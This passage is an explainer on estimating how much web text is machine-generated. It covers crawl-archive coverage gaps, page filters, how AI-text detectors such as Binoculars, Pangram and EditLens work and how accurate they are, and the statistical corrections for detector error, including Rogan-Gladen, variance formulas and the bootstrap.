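Sites don't refuse crawlers at random, so refusals can bias an estimate. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites for rules blocking 63 AI crawlers, including Common Crawl's. About 60% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one, compared with 9% of the misinformation sites.

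Newspapers also seem to contain less machine text than the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9% of articles. An archive that loses newspapers will therefore tend to overstate the machine-generated share of the web, and its estimate could rise from year to year just because more publishers had left. But the AI use in that audit was concentrated in small local papers, and most of the sites on Deck and Tameez's list are local, so losing them might bias the estimate less.

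Archives also miss pages that are more likely than average to be machine-written. Common Crawl has changed its crawling policy over the years to keep out link spam, and according to Visokay and colleagues, it doesn't crawl link-farm domains that have no outgoing links. (A link farm is a group of sites set up to raise another site's search ranking.) Text on such sites exists to fill space, and a language model is the cheapest way to produce it. The missing pages therefore bias the estimate in both directions, and it is unclear which effect is stronger.

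### How people measure an archive's coverage

To measure coverage, researchers need a list of addresses from a source other than the archive. They then count how many of those addresses the archive holds. The 2012 study with four samples of 1,000 addresses did this for public web archives in general, and found at least one copy for between 35% and 90% of the addresses, depending on the sample. The range is wide because each list has a different bias. For example, people bookmark pages that they and others like, and crawlers find those pages easily.

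In 2024, the Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of the pages it sampled from across a decade had disappeared from the web. Sawood Alam of the Internet Archive later found that the Wayback Machine had preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages. It probably covers surviving pages better, since a crawler has little time to find a page that disappears after a month. Machine-written pages on throwaway sites may well be short-lived.

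Another option is to check one archive against another, though this overestimates coverage. If 600 of 1,000 random pages from Common Crawl were also in the Wayback Machine, and the two archives found pages independently, the Wayback Machine would hold about 60% of the web. But both archives depend on crawlers that follow links, so they tend to find the same well-linked pages and miss the same obscure ones.

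None of these methods has measured the fraction of recently published pages that the archive holds, which is needed to estimate the machine-generated share of new pages. The comparisons with national domain registries come closest, but they count domains rather than pages.

### What the studies leave out themselves

Researchers remove many captured pages before running a detector. Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which removes 42% of captures overall and between 37% and 45% in each crawl.

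Much of what the length filter removes is no loss, because login screens and menus have no author in the relevant sense. But the filter also removes single posts, comments and reviews, where machine text could be common or rare. A page with 60 customer reviews passes the filter, and the detector scores it as one document, so it can miss a few machine-written reviews among the human ones. Since Visokay and colleagues estimate about twice as much machine text on long pages as on short ones, the filter probably raises the estimated overall share of machine text.

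A language filter does the same, and its effect has grown. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages was higher than their estimate for pages with no English by 0.6 percentage points in February 2023, 6.5 points in January 2025 and 15.8 points in August 2026. An English-only series and a series for all languages will therefore diverge, even if both are correct.

The estimate also depends on which pages count as "English". About 36% of the eligible pages in August 2026 were in English only, and another 25% combined English with another language. Visokay and colleagues estimate the machine-generated share at 20.2% for the mixed pages and 32.8% for the English-only ones. A filter that accepts both would give a combined share of about 28%, five points lower than one that accepts only English-only pages.

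Dolezal and colleagues score only a page's longest paragraph, and only if it has at least 100 words. This gives the detector a reasonable amount of continuous prose and excludes menus and footers. But recipes, product pages, forum threads and lists often have no paragraph that long, so the rule drops them. It may also drop a fair number of machine-written articles, because chatbots often write in short paragraphs and bullet points.

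When a page has several authors, the longest paragraph may misrepresent it. If a person writes a 150-word introduction and a model writes the ten 80-word paragraphs that follow, the page counts as human-written, although more than four-fifths of its text is machine-written. If the roles are reversed, the page counts as machine-written. Finding out which case is more common on the web would require scoring whole pages as well.

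### Bounds on what the missing pages could change

Even with perfect dates and a perfect detector, the missing pages would leave a range of possible answers. Suppose an archive holds a fraction *c* of all new pages, and a share *a* of the pages it holds is machine text. If none of the missing pages were machine text, the share for all new pages would be *ca*. If all of them were, it would be *ca* + (1 − *c*). The true share has to lie between these two extremes:

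$$ca \le \text{true share} \le ca + (1 - c)$$

With *a* = 0.35 and an illustrative *c* of 0.7, the range runs from 24.5% to 54.5%. Keeping *a* at 0.35, the range is 31.5% to 41.5% if *c* = 0.9 and 17.5% to 67.5% if *c* = 0.5. Its width always equals the missing fraction, 1 − *c*, so a larger sample from the same archive doesn't narrow it. Economists call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who developed them for problems such as surveys in which some people don't answer.

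The same arithmetic applies to pages that researchers exclude on purpose. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of eligible pages contain machine text, and 58% of captures are eligible. For all captured pages, the bounds are therefore about 14% and 56%. The upper bound is unrealistic because it assumes that every excluded page contains machine text, including login screens. Researchers can rule out most worst cases like this with fairly modest outside knowledge.

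Let *m* be the machine-written share among the missing pages. The true share is then *ca* + (1 − *c*)*m*, so anything that limits *m* narrows the range. If *m* is between 10% and 60%, the range for *c* = 0.7 shrinks to between 27.5% and 42.5%. Studies of particular kinds of page can provide such limits. Suppose newspaper articles make up 5 of the 30 missing percentage points, and 9% of them are machine text, as in the audit of American newspapers. The range would then be 25% to 50%, even if we knew nothing about the other missing pages.

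Researchers could also assume that missing pages contain at least as high a share of machine text as archived ones, on the grounds that crawlers overlook obscure sites, which have more of it. That would raise the lower bound from 24.5% to 35%. The assumption became harder to defend when large publishers began to leave the archives, because their departure adds human-written pages to the missing ones.

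The better remedy is to sample the missing pages directly, as the Slovak study did with missing domains. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate *m* to within about five percentage points. Because the missing pages are only 30% of the total in this example, that error would add only about 1.5 points of uncertainty to the share for all new pages. Getting a list of missing pages to sample from is harder. Publishers could provide one for the articles they withhold, but only the platforms could sample posts behind a login.

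## How do text detectors decide, and how often are they right?

The web studies use two kinds of detector. Binoculars relies on how predictable the wording is and needs no training on examples of machine text. Pangram and EditLens are supervised classifiers, which learn from example texts of known origin. Open Pangram, the detector in the Pew Research Center study, is a released version of EditLens.

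### Binoculars

A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. A text's log-perplexity measures how improbable its actual tokens are, on average, according to these probabilities. Machine text tends to have low log-perplexity because language models usually generate probable words.

Perplexity alone is a poor test, because unusual subjects raise it whether a person or a machine is writing. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a few sentences GPT-4 wrote about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Their log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector that used only perplexity would attribute them to a person.

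Binoculars allows for the subject by using two language models. It divides the log-perplexity of the text by the log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other:

$$B = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i} \log q_i(x_i)}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\log q_i(v)}$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens, *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, and *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. The two models' probabilities are *p* and *q*. Hans and colleagues used two closely related models, Falcon-7B for *p* and Falcon-7B-Instruct for *q*.

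Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three words.

| Next word | *p* | *q* | Surprise (−log *q*) | Score if the author chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| sofa | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| moon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.50 |

The denominator is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.92, and the score is the surprise of the chosen word divided by 0.92. A text full of choices like "mat" gets a low score. Binoculars flags any text that scores below a threshold, 0.901 in the original paper. If a hundred words were equally likely to come next, each would have a surprise of 4.6, the denominator would also be 4.6, and the score would be 1. An unusual subject therefore raises both the numerator and the denominator. The capybara text scored 0.73, so Binoculars flagged it.

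### Pangram and EditLens

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram Labs, trained its first detector. For each human-written text, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror", a text of the same kind on the same subject. These pairs keep the classifier from treating a subject as a sign of machine writing. The developers then searched for human texts that the classifier wrongly flagged as machine-generated, added them and their mirrors to the training data, and retrained it.

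Some patterns a classifier can use are simple. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times.

Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, set out to measure how much a model had changed a text. They collected human-written reviews, stories, news and educational pages from before 2022. Commercial language models then edited these texts, following instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to rewriting everything. For each pair, Thai and colleagues calculated a distance *d* between the original and the edited version, using a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. In the simplest version of their method, they turned the distance into a score between 0 and 1:

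$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le 0.03 \\ (d - 0.03)/0.12 & \text{if } 0.03 < d < 0.15 \\ 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0.15 \end{cases}$$

An added comma scores 0, and an edit with a distance of 0.09 scores 0.5. A language model was then trained to predict this score from the edited text alone, since the original of a page found on the web isn't available. The predicted score therefore estimates how heavily a model edited the text. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model wrote half the words, or that there is a 50% chance of machine authorship.

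*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* uses a version of EditLens built on Meta's Llama model and classifies scores below 0.16 as human, from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and above 0.63 as AI-generated. By these cut-offs, the Pew team's threshold of 0.2 is near the bottom of the edited range, so their 10% includes pages that AI edited but didn't write.

In tests by Thai and colleagues, the best version of EditLens put 90.2% of texts in the right class. It did somewhat worse on emails, which it had not seen in training, and on text from an unfamiliar language model. The score EditLens gives a text also doesn't show where the editing happened. *MixDetect* (2026), which estimates AI editing word by word, points out that light polishing throughout a text and heavy rewriting of one part can give the same score.

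Pangram's commercial detector first labeled partial AI involvement in version 3.0, according to EdTech Chronicle. This version divides a text into overlapping windows, classifies each one, and reports what fractions of the text are AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written. A researcher who wants to count pages still has to decide how large a fraction makes a page AI-generated.

### Why a detector has no single accuracy

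Raising the threshold of a detector like EditLens makes it flag fewer human-written pages but miss more machine-written ones. The table shows this for an invented detector at three thresholds.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Accuracy if half the pages are machine-written | Accuracy if 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 15% | 92% | 98.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 40% | 80% | 97.9% |

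The lowest threshold gives the best accuracy on the first collection, and the middle one does on the second. A useless detector can also have high accuracy, since a program that never flagged anything would classify about 95% of the second collection correctly. To estimate prevalence, researchers need the two error rates separately, at the threshold they use.

The best threshold also depends on which error is worse. A university that accuses students of cheating wants very few false positives, whereas more may be acceptable when a search engine filters spam. Binoculars therefore has two recommended thresholds, one for overall accuracy and one for a low false positive rate. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) tested both.

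A better detector can reduce both errors at once, but only to a limit. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, considers an ideal detector that knows exactly how likely every possible text is to come from a person, *P*ₕ(*x*), and from a model, *P*ₐ(*x*). With equal numbers of human and machine texts, its average error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x),\,P_A(x)\}$$

The sum measures how much the two kinds of writing overlap. If they are identical, the sum is 1 and a detector does no better than chance. If the sum is 0.1, no detector can have an average error below 5%. A longer text usually contains more evidence, which is one reason detectors do better on long pages.

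Researchers can also compare detectors without choosing a threshold, using a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Hans and colleagues found that a high AUROC is often a poor indicator of how many machine texts a detector catches when its false positive rate has to stay below 1%.

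### Why a 1% false positive rate doesn't carry over

To set a false positive rate of 1%, researchers score a collection of human texts and choose the threshold that only 1% of them exceed. The same threshold can give a very different rate on other human texts. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold for English this way, using human texts from the EditLens collection. On web pages archived before 2022, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language.

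A small shift in scores can make a detector wrongly flag several times as many human texts. If the scores of human texts in the test collection follow a bell curve, the threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If human web pages score half a standard deviation higher on average, about 3.4% of them exceed the threshold. If they score a whole standard deviation higher, about 9% do.

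Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, so a detector's test result applies only to the kind of text it was tested on. He contrasts two studies of exam essays. In 2023, researchers ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of them, but only 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary. Several early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict, and a limited vocabulary makes a text easier to predict. Another team built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions exam and reported near-perfect results, with no disadvantage for non-native writers. The first study tested older detectors, but the web contains far more kinds of writing than either exam.

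### How Dolezal and colleagues chose their detector

Dolezal and colleagues chose Pangram v3 after comparing four detectors. The other three were Binoculars; Desklib, an open supervised classifier; and DivEye, which measures how the predictability of the words varies within a text.

| Test | Binoculars | Desklib | DivEye | Pangram v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text length (1 to 500 words) | Near-perfect above 50 words | Near-perfect above 50 words | Weaker, though better on long texts | Near-perfect above 50 words |
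| Same text as plain text and inside HTML | Caught 100% and 88.6% | Scores shifted slightly | Scores did not overlap | No change |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Claude hardest | Slight difficulty with Gemini | Gemini hardest | Similar on all three |
| Five OpenAI models, from davinci-002 to GPT-4o | Steady | Steady | Varied | Missed the two oldest |
| English, French, Japanese, Mandarin and Spanish | Failed on Japanese; scores shifted between the others | Good only on English and Spanish | Good only on English | Good on all five |

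Binoculars did badly on very short texts. At 1 to 10 words, it caught 61.6% of the machine-generated texts and wrongly flagged 35% of the human-written ones. At 11 to 50 words, those rates were 96.6% and 17.9%.

The comparison used only 20 machine and 20 human texts for each length bin. The percentages for Binoculars probably combine several bins, since 61.6% is not a possible share of 20 texts. Even if a detector classifies all 20 human texts correctly, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A test this small can rule out a detector that fails badly, but it can't measure error rates precisely enough to correct a prevalence estimate.

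The reasons for preferring Pangram to Desklib are also weaker than they look. Desklib did better across model versions, but Dolezal and colleagues gave more weight to how well the detectors handled HTML and different languages, because their corpus consists of "multilingual archived web pages". Yet they extracted the plain text from each page and kept only English, so neither HTML nor language should have affected their estimate much. A better reason was that Pangram has a separate class for AI-assisted text. But none of the five tests measured how well Pangram recognises such text, which is included in their figure of 35%.

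### Larger tests

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran a much larger test of three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero). They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models each write a matching passage for every human one. Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.9979 for every combination of model and genre, while GPTZero's fell to 0.96 on some restaurant reviews. An older open classifier, trained on GPT-2 output, often did no better than guessing, which shows how badly a classifier can do on text from models much newer than its training examples.

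On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for machine text or the reverse. It was the only detector tested that kept false positives at or below 0.5% without missing many more machine texts. It also caught most machine text that another program had reworded to avoid detection.

These results probably overstate how well Pangram does on web pages. The machine passages came entirely from a model, and the human ones came from well-known public collections, some of which the companies may have used for training. For some results, Jabarian and Imas also chose each detector's threshold on the same passages they used to measure its errors, which makes the error rates look lower.

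In the newest independent comparison, from October 2026, Visokay and colleagues evaluated two versions of EditLens, two of Binoculars, and the commercial detector Pangram 4. On RAID, a large public collection of text from many language models, Open Pangram had an AUROC of 0.939, and the next best open detector had 0.871.

Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of machine-written texts in its original test, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It did much worse on the web pages studied by Visokay and colleagues, who estimated the share of machine-written pages it flags minus the share of human-written pages it flags. This difference would be 1 for a perfect detector, but for Binoculars it was between −0.06 and 0.04, depending on the kind of page, so its flags were almost uninformative. These estimates come from a statistical model rather than pages of known authorship,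 but they are a strong reason not to use uncorrected Binoculars flags to estimate how much of the web is machine-generated.

Agreement between detectors is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. On the RAID benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine-generated texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. The Pew team's check, in which two Pangram detectors agreed on 96% of pages, would therefore leave many shared misses undetected.

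Detectors from different companies can disagree considerably on real text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 500 that it had classed as human. GPTZero classed 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI-generated. Nobody knows which detector was right about these 118 articles. Both detectors had an AUROC above 0.98 on news in Jabarian and Imas's test, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that detectors will agree on actual newspapers.

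### When a person and a model write together

Most of these tests assume that every text has one correct label. If a person and a model wrote a text together, the correct label depends on how "machine-generated" is defined. To study this, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, built AITDNA, a collection of 362 texts, 95 of them written without AI. They asked 99 people to write in an editor that could call on a language model to continue or revise the text and that recorded the origin of every token. On average, a model wrote 51% of the tokens, and the text switched between human and machine writing about 23 times.

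To label a whole text, Dycke and colleagues choose a cut-off τ (tau):

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{AI} & \text{if } \dfrac{\text{tokens written by a model}}{\text{all tokens}} \ge \tau \\ \text{human} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model wrote 30% of a text and a detector flags it. The flag is correct if a text counts as machine-generated when a model wrote at least 10% of it, but it is a false positive if the minimum is 50%.

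Dycke and colleagues counted a text as human if a model wrote up to half of its tokens. By that definition, they found false positive rates of 15.5% for Pangram and 11.5% for GPTZero, far above the rates in Jabarian and Imas's test. The reported figures imply that 148 texts counted as human, 53 of which were co-written with a model. Pangram's rate corresponds to 23 false positives, all of which could have been co-written texts.

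Detectors also treat co-written text differently. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of the co-written texts in AITDNA, while Binoculars flagged 34.1%. If many web pages are co-written, the two detectors would give very different estimates even if both classified single-author text perfectly.

Counting tokens is only one reasonable standard. If a model replaces every word of a person's article with a synonym, all the words come from the model but the ideas are still the person's. Thai and colleagues consider such a text mixed, so they measure how much the text changed instead of assigning each word to an author. Translation raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a model may have produced every word of a page that a person wrote in another language. Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope, according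 to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026).

The finished text may not show whether a person or a model wrote the first draft. The EditLens score fell by 0.33 on average when experts revised machine-written texts, and rose by 0.38 when a model edited human-written texts once. A human draft heavily edited by a model can therefore get the same score as a machine draft revised by a person. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, concludes from earlier research that human editing weakens detection more than a change of language model does.

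Dolezal and colleagues count edited and generated text together, so they don't have to separate the two. Their estimate then depends on how much editing a page needs before it counts. Because grammar correction is common, a small change in that cut-off could add or remove many pages.

### Pangram's part in the studies

Pangram Labs made the main detector in three of the largest web studies. Dolezal and colleagues used its commercial service, while the Pew team and Visokay and colleagues used Open Pangram. Company staff also co-wrote the EditLens paper and the newspaper study.

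Pangram supported two of the web studies. It gave Dolezal and colleagues a research grant to pay for using its detector. They state that they applied for the grant only after comparing the detectors and choosing Pangram, and that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Visokay and colleagues received research credits from Pangram, and state that it did not direct their decisions or see the paper before release. Jabarian and Imas, whose results favour Pangram most strongly, declare no conflict of interest and list funding from the University of Chicago and Google's cloud research programme.

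Cost helps explain why researchers accept such support. Dycke and colleagues left Pangram and GPTZero out of a wider comparison because running both on every collection would have cost more than $1,500. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on only 20,100 of their 5.1 million web pages, partly because it charges by the word.

Pangram's detectors may fail on the same kinds of text, so similar results from two of these studies confirm each other less strongly than they would if the studies used unrelated detectors. Nothing in the papers suggests that Pangram influenced the results.

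## What does detector error do to the estimate, and how is it corrected?

If researchers know a detector's false positive rate and its miss rate, they can use a short formula to calculate the true share of machine-generated text from the share the detector flagged. They rarely know both rates well, and an error in the miss rate can shift the estimate by ten percentage points or more without changing the stated margin of error.

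### Deriving the correction

Let π be the true share of machine-written pages, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the miss rate. The detector flags a fraction 1 − *m* of the machine-written pages and a fraction *f* of the human-written ones, so the flagged share *p* is

$$p = \pi(1 - m) + (1 - \pi)f$$

Collecting the terms in π gives *p* = *f* + π(1 − *f* − *m*), and therefore

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{1 - f - m}$$

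The detector would flag a share *f* of pages even if all of them were human-written, and a share 1 − *m* if all of them were machine-written. As the true machine-written share goes from 0 to 100%, the flagged share therefore goes only from *f* to 1 − *m*, and the formula rescales that range to 0–100%.

In the invented sample of 1,000 pages at the start, the detector flagged 254 pages and had a false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%. The formula gives (0.254 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78 = 0.30, which is the correct share. The formula can't be used to identify which 300 pages are machine-written.

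Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a health study in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%.

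### What has to carry over from the test

The correction assumes that the detector has the same two error rates on the pages being counted as on the test collection. The test collection doesn't need to have the same mix of human and machine text as the web, which is an advantage over some alternatives.

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 27.5%. In a test on 500 human and 500 machine texts, about 97% of its flags are right, and about 22% of the texts it leaves unflagged are machine-written. Those two percentages depend on half the test texts being machine-written, so applying them to the web can give a badly wrong estimate. If only 5% of web pages are machine-written, the detector flags about 5.5% of all pages, and the calculation gives 0.055 × 97% + 0.945 × 22%, or about 26%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge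 Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language models that grade the answers of other models.

Other methods can give more precise estimates, but they need true labels for a sample of the items being counted. One is prediction-powered inference, which measures the error in the automatic labels on that sample and adjusts the total to correct for it. A company can get true labels for a chatbot's answers by paying people to check some of them. Web researchers have no such labels for the pages they count, so they have to measure the detector's error rates on other texts and assume the rates are the same on those pages.

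That assumption can fail even when the test is large. If the web contains kinds of human writing that the detector flags more often than the test texts, *f* is too low and the corrected share is too high. If people publish machine text that is harder to detect than the test texts, *m* is too low and the corrected share is too low.

### When the errors matter

Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, published in October 2025, estimated a false positive rate of 4.2% from articles that predate ChatGPT and a miss rate of 0.6% from articles the firm generated with GPT-4o. The table shows the corrected estimates that the formula gives with these rates for various flagged shares.

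| Flagged share | Corrected share | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −1.3% | −4.3 |
| 5% | 0.8% | −4.2 |
| 10% | 6.1% | −3.9 |
| 35% | 32.4% | −2.6 |
| 50% | 48.1% | −1.9 |
| 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |
| 95% | 95.4% | +0.4 |

The correction hardly matters when the detector flags 50% of pages, but it removes most of the estimate when the detector flags only 5%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 42 of those 50 flagged pages would be human-written. The same detector can therefore be good enough for recent articles from content sites and nearly useless for government pages, where machine text is scarce.

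Subtracting π from both sides of the first equation gives the error in the flagged share:

$$p - \pi = (1 - \pi)f - \pi m$$

False positives push the flagged share up in proportion to the amount of human text, and misses push it down in proportion to the amount of machine text. The errors cancel when

$$\pi = \frac{f}{f + m}$$

With Graphite's rates this happens at 87.5%, so the flagged share is too high in almost any realistic sample. For a detector with a false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 27.5%, it happens at 6.8%, and the flagged share is too low whenever machine text is more common than that. On the web of 2026, such a detector would therefore underestimate the share of machine text, even though it wrongly flags some human writing.

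Graphite's newer study, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, used three detectors with false positive rates between 1.4% and 1.8% and average miss rates between 0.07% and 2%. It reports the average flagged share, 49.9%, without a correction. The corrected figure is between 49.2% and 50.0%, depending on which rates are used, so omitting the correction changes the estimate little if those rates are accurate. If the detectors actually missed 20% of the machine-written articles on the web, a flagged share of 49.9% would mean a true share of about 61%.

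Errors also affect trends, though in a different way. If both rates stay the same between two dates, the false positives cancel in the subtraction:

$$p_2 - p_1 = (1 - f - m)(\pi_2 - \pi_1)$$

With a false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 27.5%, a true rise of 10 points shows up as a rise of about 7. An uncorrected trend is therefore more reliable than an uncorrected level, provided that the error rates don't change. They may well change, because people switch to newer language models. If the miss rate of Graphite's original detector had risen from 0.6% to 10%, the true share could have risen from 48.1% to 53.4% while the flagged share stayed at 50%. Graphite acknowledges that newer models may be harder to detect, but doesn't calculate how this would affect the plateau it reports.

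### Impossible results and useless detectors

The formula gives a negative share, which is impossible, whenever the detector flags a smaller share of the sample than its assumed false positive rate. This commonly happens because a small sample contains few false positives by chance, or because the assumed rate is wrong for these pages. If the detector flags 3 of 100 pages, the flagged share has a margin of error of about three points, so a false positive rate of 4.2% is still believable. If it flags 300 of 10,000, the margin is only a third of a point, and a wrong assumed rate is the more likely explanation.

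Borrowing an error rate from another study can easily produce a negative estimate. For example, Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 1% of .edu and .gov pages with Open Pangram. Correcting that figure with a miss rate of 27.5% and the 4.5% false positive rate that Visokay and colleagues measured for the same detector would put the machine-written share of those pages at about −5%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 4.5% was measured at a different threshold and on a different mix of pages.

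Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero. That is reasonable for a single estimate, as long as they also report the upper end of the interval, but in a series it biases the average upward. If the true share is zero for twelve months and chance puts half the monthly estimates below zero and half above, replacing the negative ones with zero makes the yearly average positive.

The formula can also give a share above 100%, when the share of pages flagged is higher than the detector's sensitivity (the share it would flag if every page were machine-written). Like negative estimates, estimates above 100% rule out some combinations of error rates. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which the observed share is 30%. If specificity is above 70%, sensitivity must be at least 30%, because otherwise the share of positive results could not reach 30%.

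The denominator, 1 − *f* − *m*, is known as Youden's *J*. When *J* is 0, the formula fails because the flagged share would be the same whatever the true share was. When *J* is close to 0, the estimate is very unstable. The highest *J* that Binoculars reached on the web pages studied by Visokay and colleagues was 0.04. Dividing by 0.04 turns an error of one percentage point in the flagged share into an error of 25 points in the estimate.

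When a detector flags nothing, the correction formula gives an estimate of zero or less. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on a chatbot that takes food orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flagged rate of zero can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human data.

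That conclusion is right for their check, whose sensitivity might be zero, but not for every detector. If a detector flags none of 1,000 random pages, its flagging rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If researchers also know that it catches 72.5% of machine text on such pages, the true share of machine text is below about 0.4%.

### How uncertain the corrected share is

Researchers estimate *p*, *f* and *m* from finite samples, so all three have a margin of error. The variance of the corrected share combines them:

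$$\text{Var}(\pi) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_{\text{human}}} + \pi^2\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_{\text{machine}}}}{(1-f-m)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of web pages in the main sample, *n*<sub>human</sub> is the number of human-written texts used to measure the false positive rate, and *n*<sub>machine</sub> is the number of machine-generated texts used to measure the miss rate. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error.

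The term with *n* is ordinary sampling error, as in an opinion poll. The term with *n*<sub>human</sub> is the uncertainty about the false positive rate. Its weight, (1 − π)², is largest when nearly all pages are human-written, since that is when false positives matter most. The term with *n*<sub>machine</sub> is the uncertainty about the miss rate, and its weight grows with the share of machine text. The denominator magnifies all three terms. At a *J* of 0.7 the standard error is 1.4 times what it would be at a *J* of 1, and at 0.35 it is 2.9 times.

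In the HIV example, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate of 2.4%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. Adding a few hundred more would have reduced the standard error far more than testing thousands more participants in East Africa.

Suppose a detector flags 35% of the sampled web pages, with a measured false positive rate of 2% and a measured miss rate of 27.5%. The corrected share of machine-generated pages is then 46.8%. The table shows the 95% margin of error for different sample sizes.

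| Web pages | Human test texts | Machine test texts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | ±6.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±2.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | ±1.6 points |

Starting from the second row, adding 9,000 machine texts to the detector test narrows the margin more than adding 990,000 web pages to the sample. Lee and colleagues point out that with an unlimited sample of web pages, the width of the interval would depend only on the size of the detector test. They recommend starting with a small pilot test and then deciding how many texts of each kind to add. With these rates, about three-quarters of the test texts should be machine-written. If only 1% of the web pages were machine-written, about 97% of the test texts should be human-written.

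If many pages come from the same site, the sampling term has to be multiplied by the design effect. So does the term for the human test texts, if those texts are web pages.

It also relies on a bell-curve approximation, which works badly for small tests and rare errors. The HIV interval would run from about −5% to 10%, although a negative prevalence is impossible. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes Rogan and Gladen's interval as known to perform poorly for this reason. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds one imaginary correct result and one imaginary error to each half of the detector test. Without an adjustment, even a very small test would contribute no uncertainty if it found no errors.

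### The bootstrap

Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty with a simulation method called the bootstrap. They draw 10,000 pages at random from their 10,000 sampled pages, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some pages appear more than once and others not at all. They resample the human test texts and the machine test texts separately in the same way. They then recalculate *p*, *f* and *m* from the three new samples and put them into the correction formula to get a new estimate. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the estimates forms the interval.

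Resampling accounts for the same three sources of uncertainty as the variance formula, without assuming that the estimate follows a bell curve. It can also handle more complicated designs. For example, if the pages come in groups from the same sites, researchers can resample whole sites instead of single pages. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends resampling whatever unit the study sampled.

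The bootstrap shares one weakness with the unadjusted formula. If a detector made no errors on the 20 texts in its test, it makes none in any resample of those texts, so the simulation treats its error rate as exactly zero.

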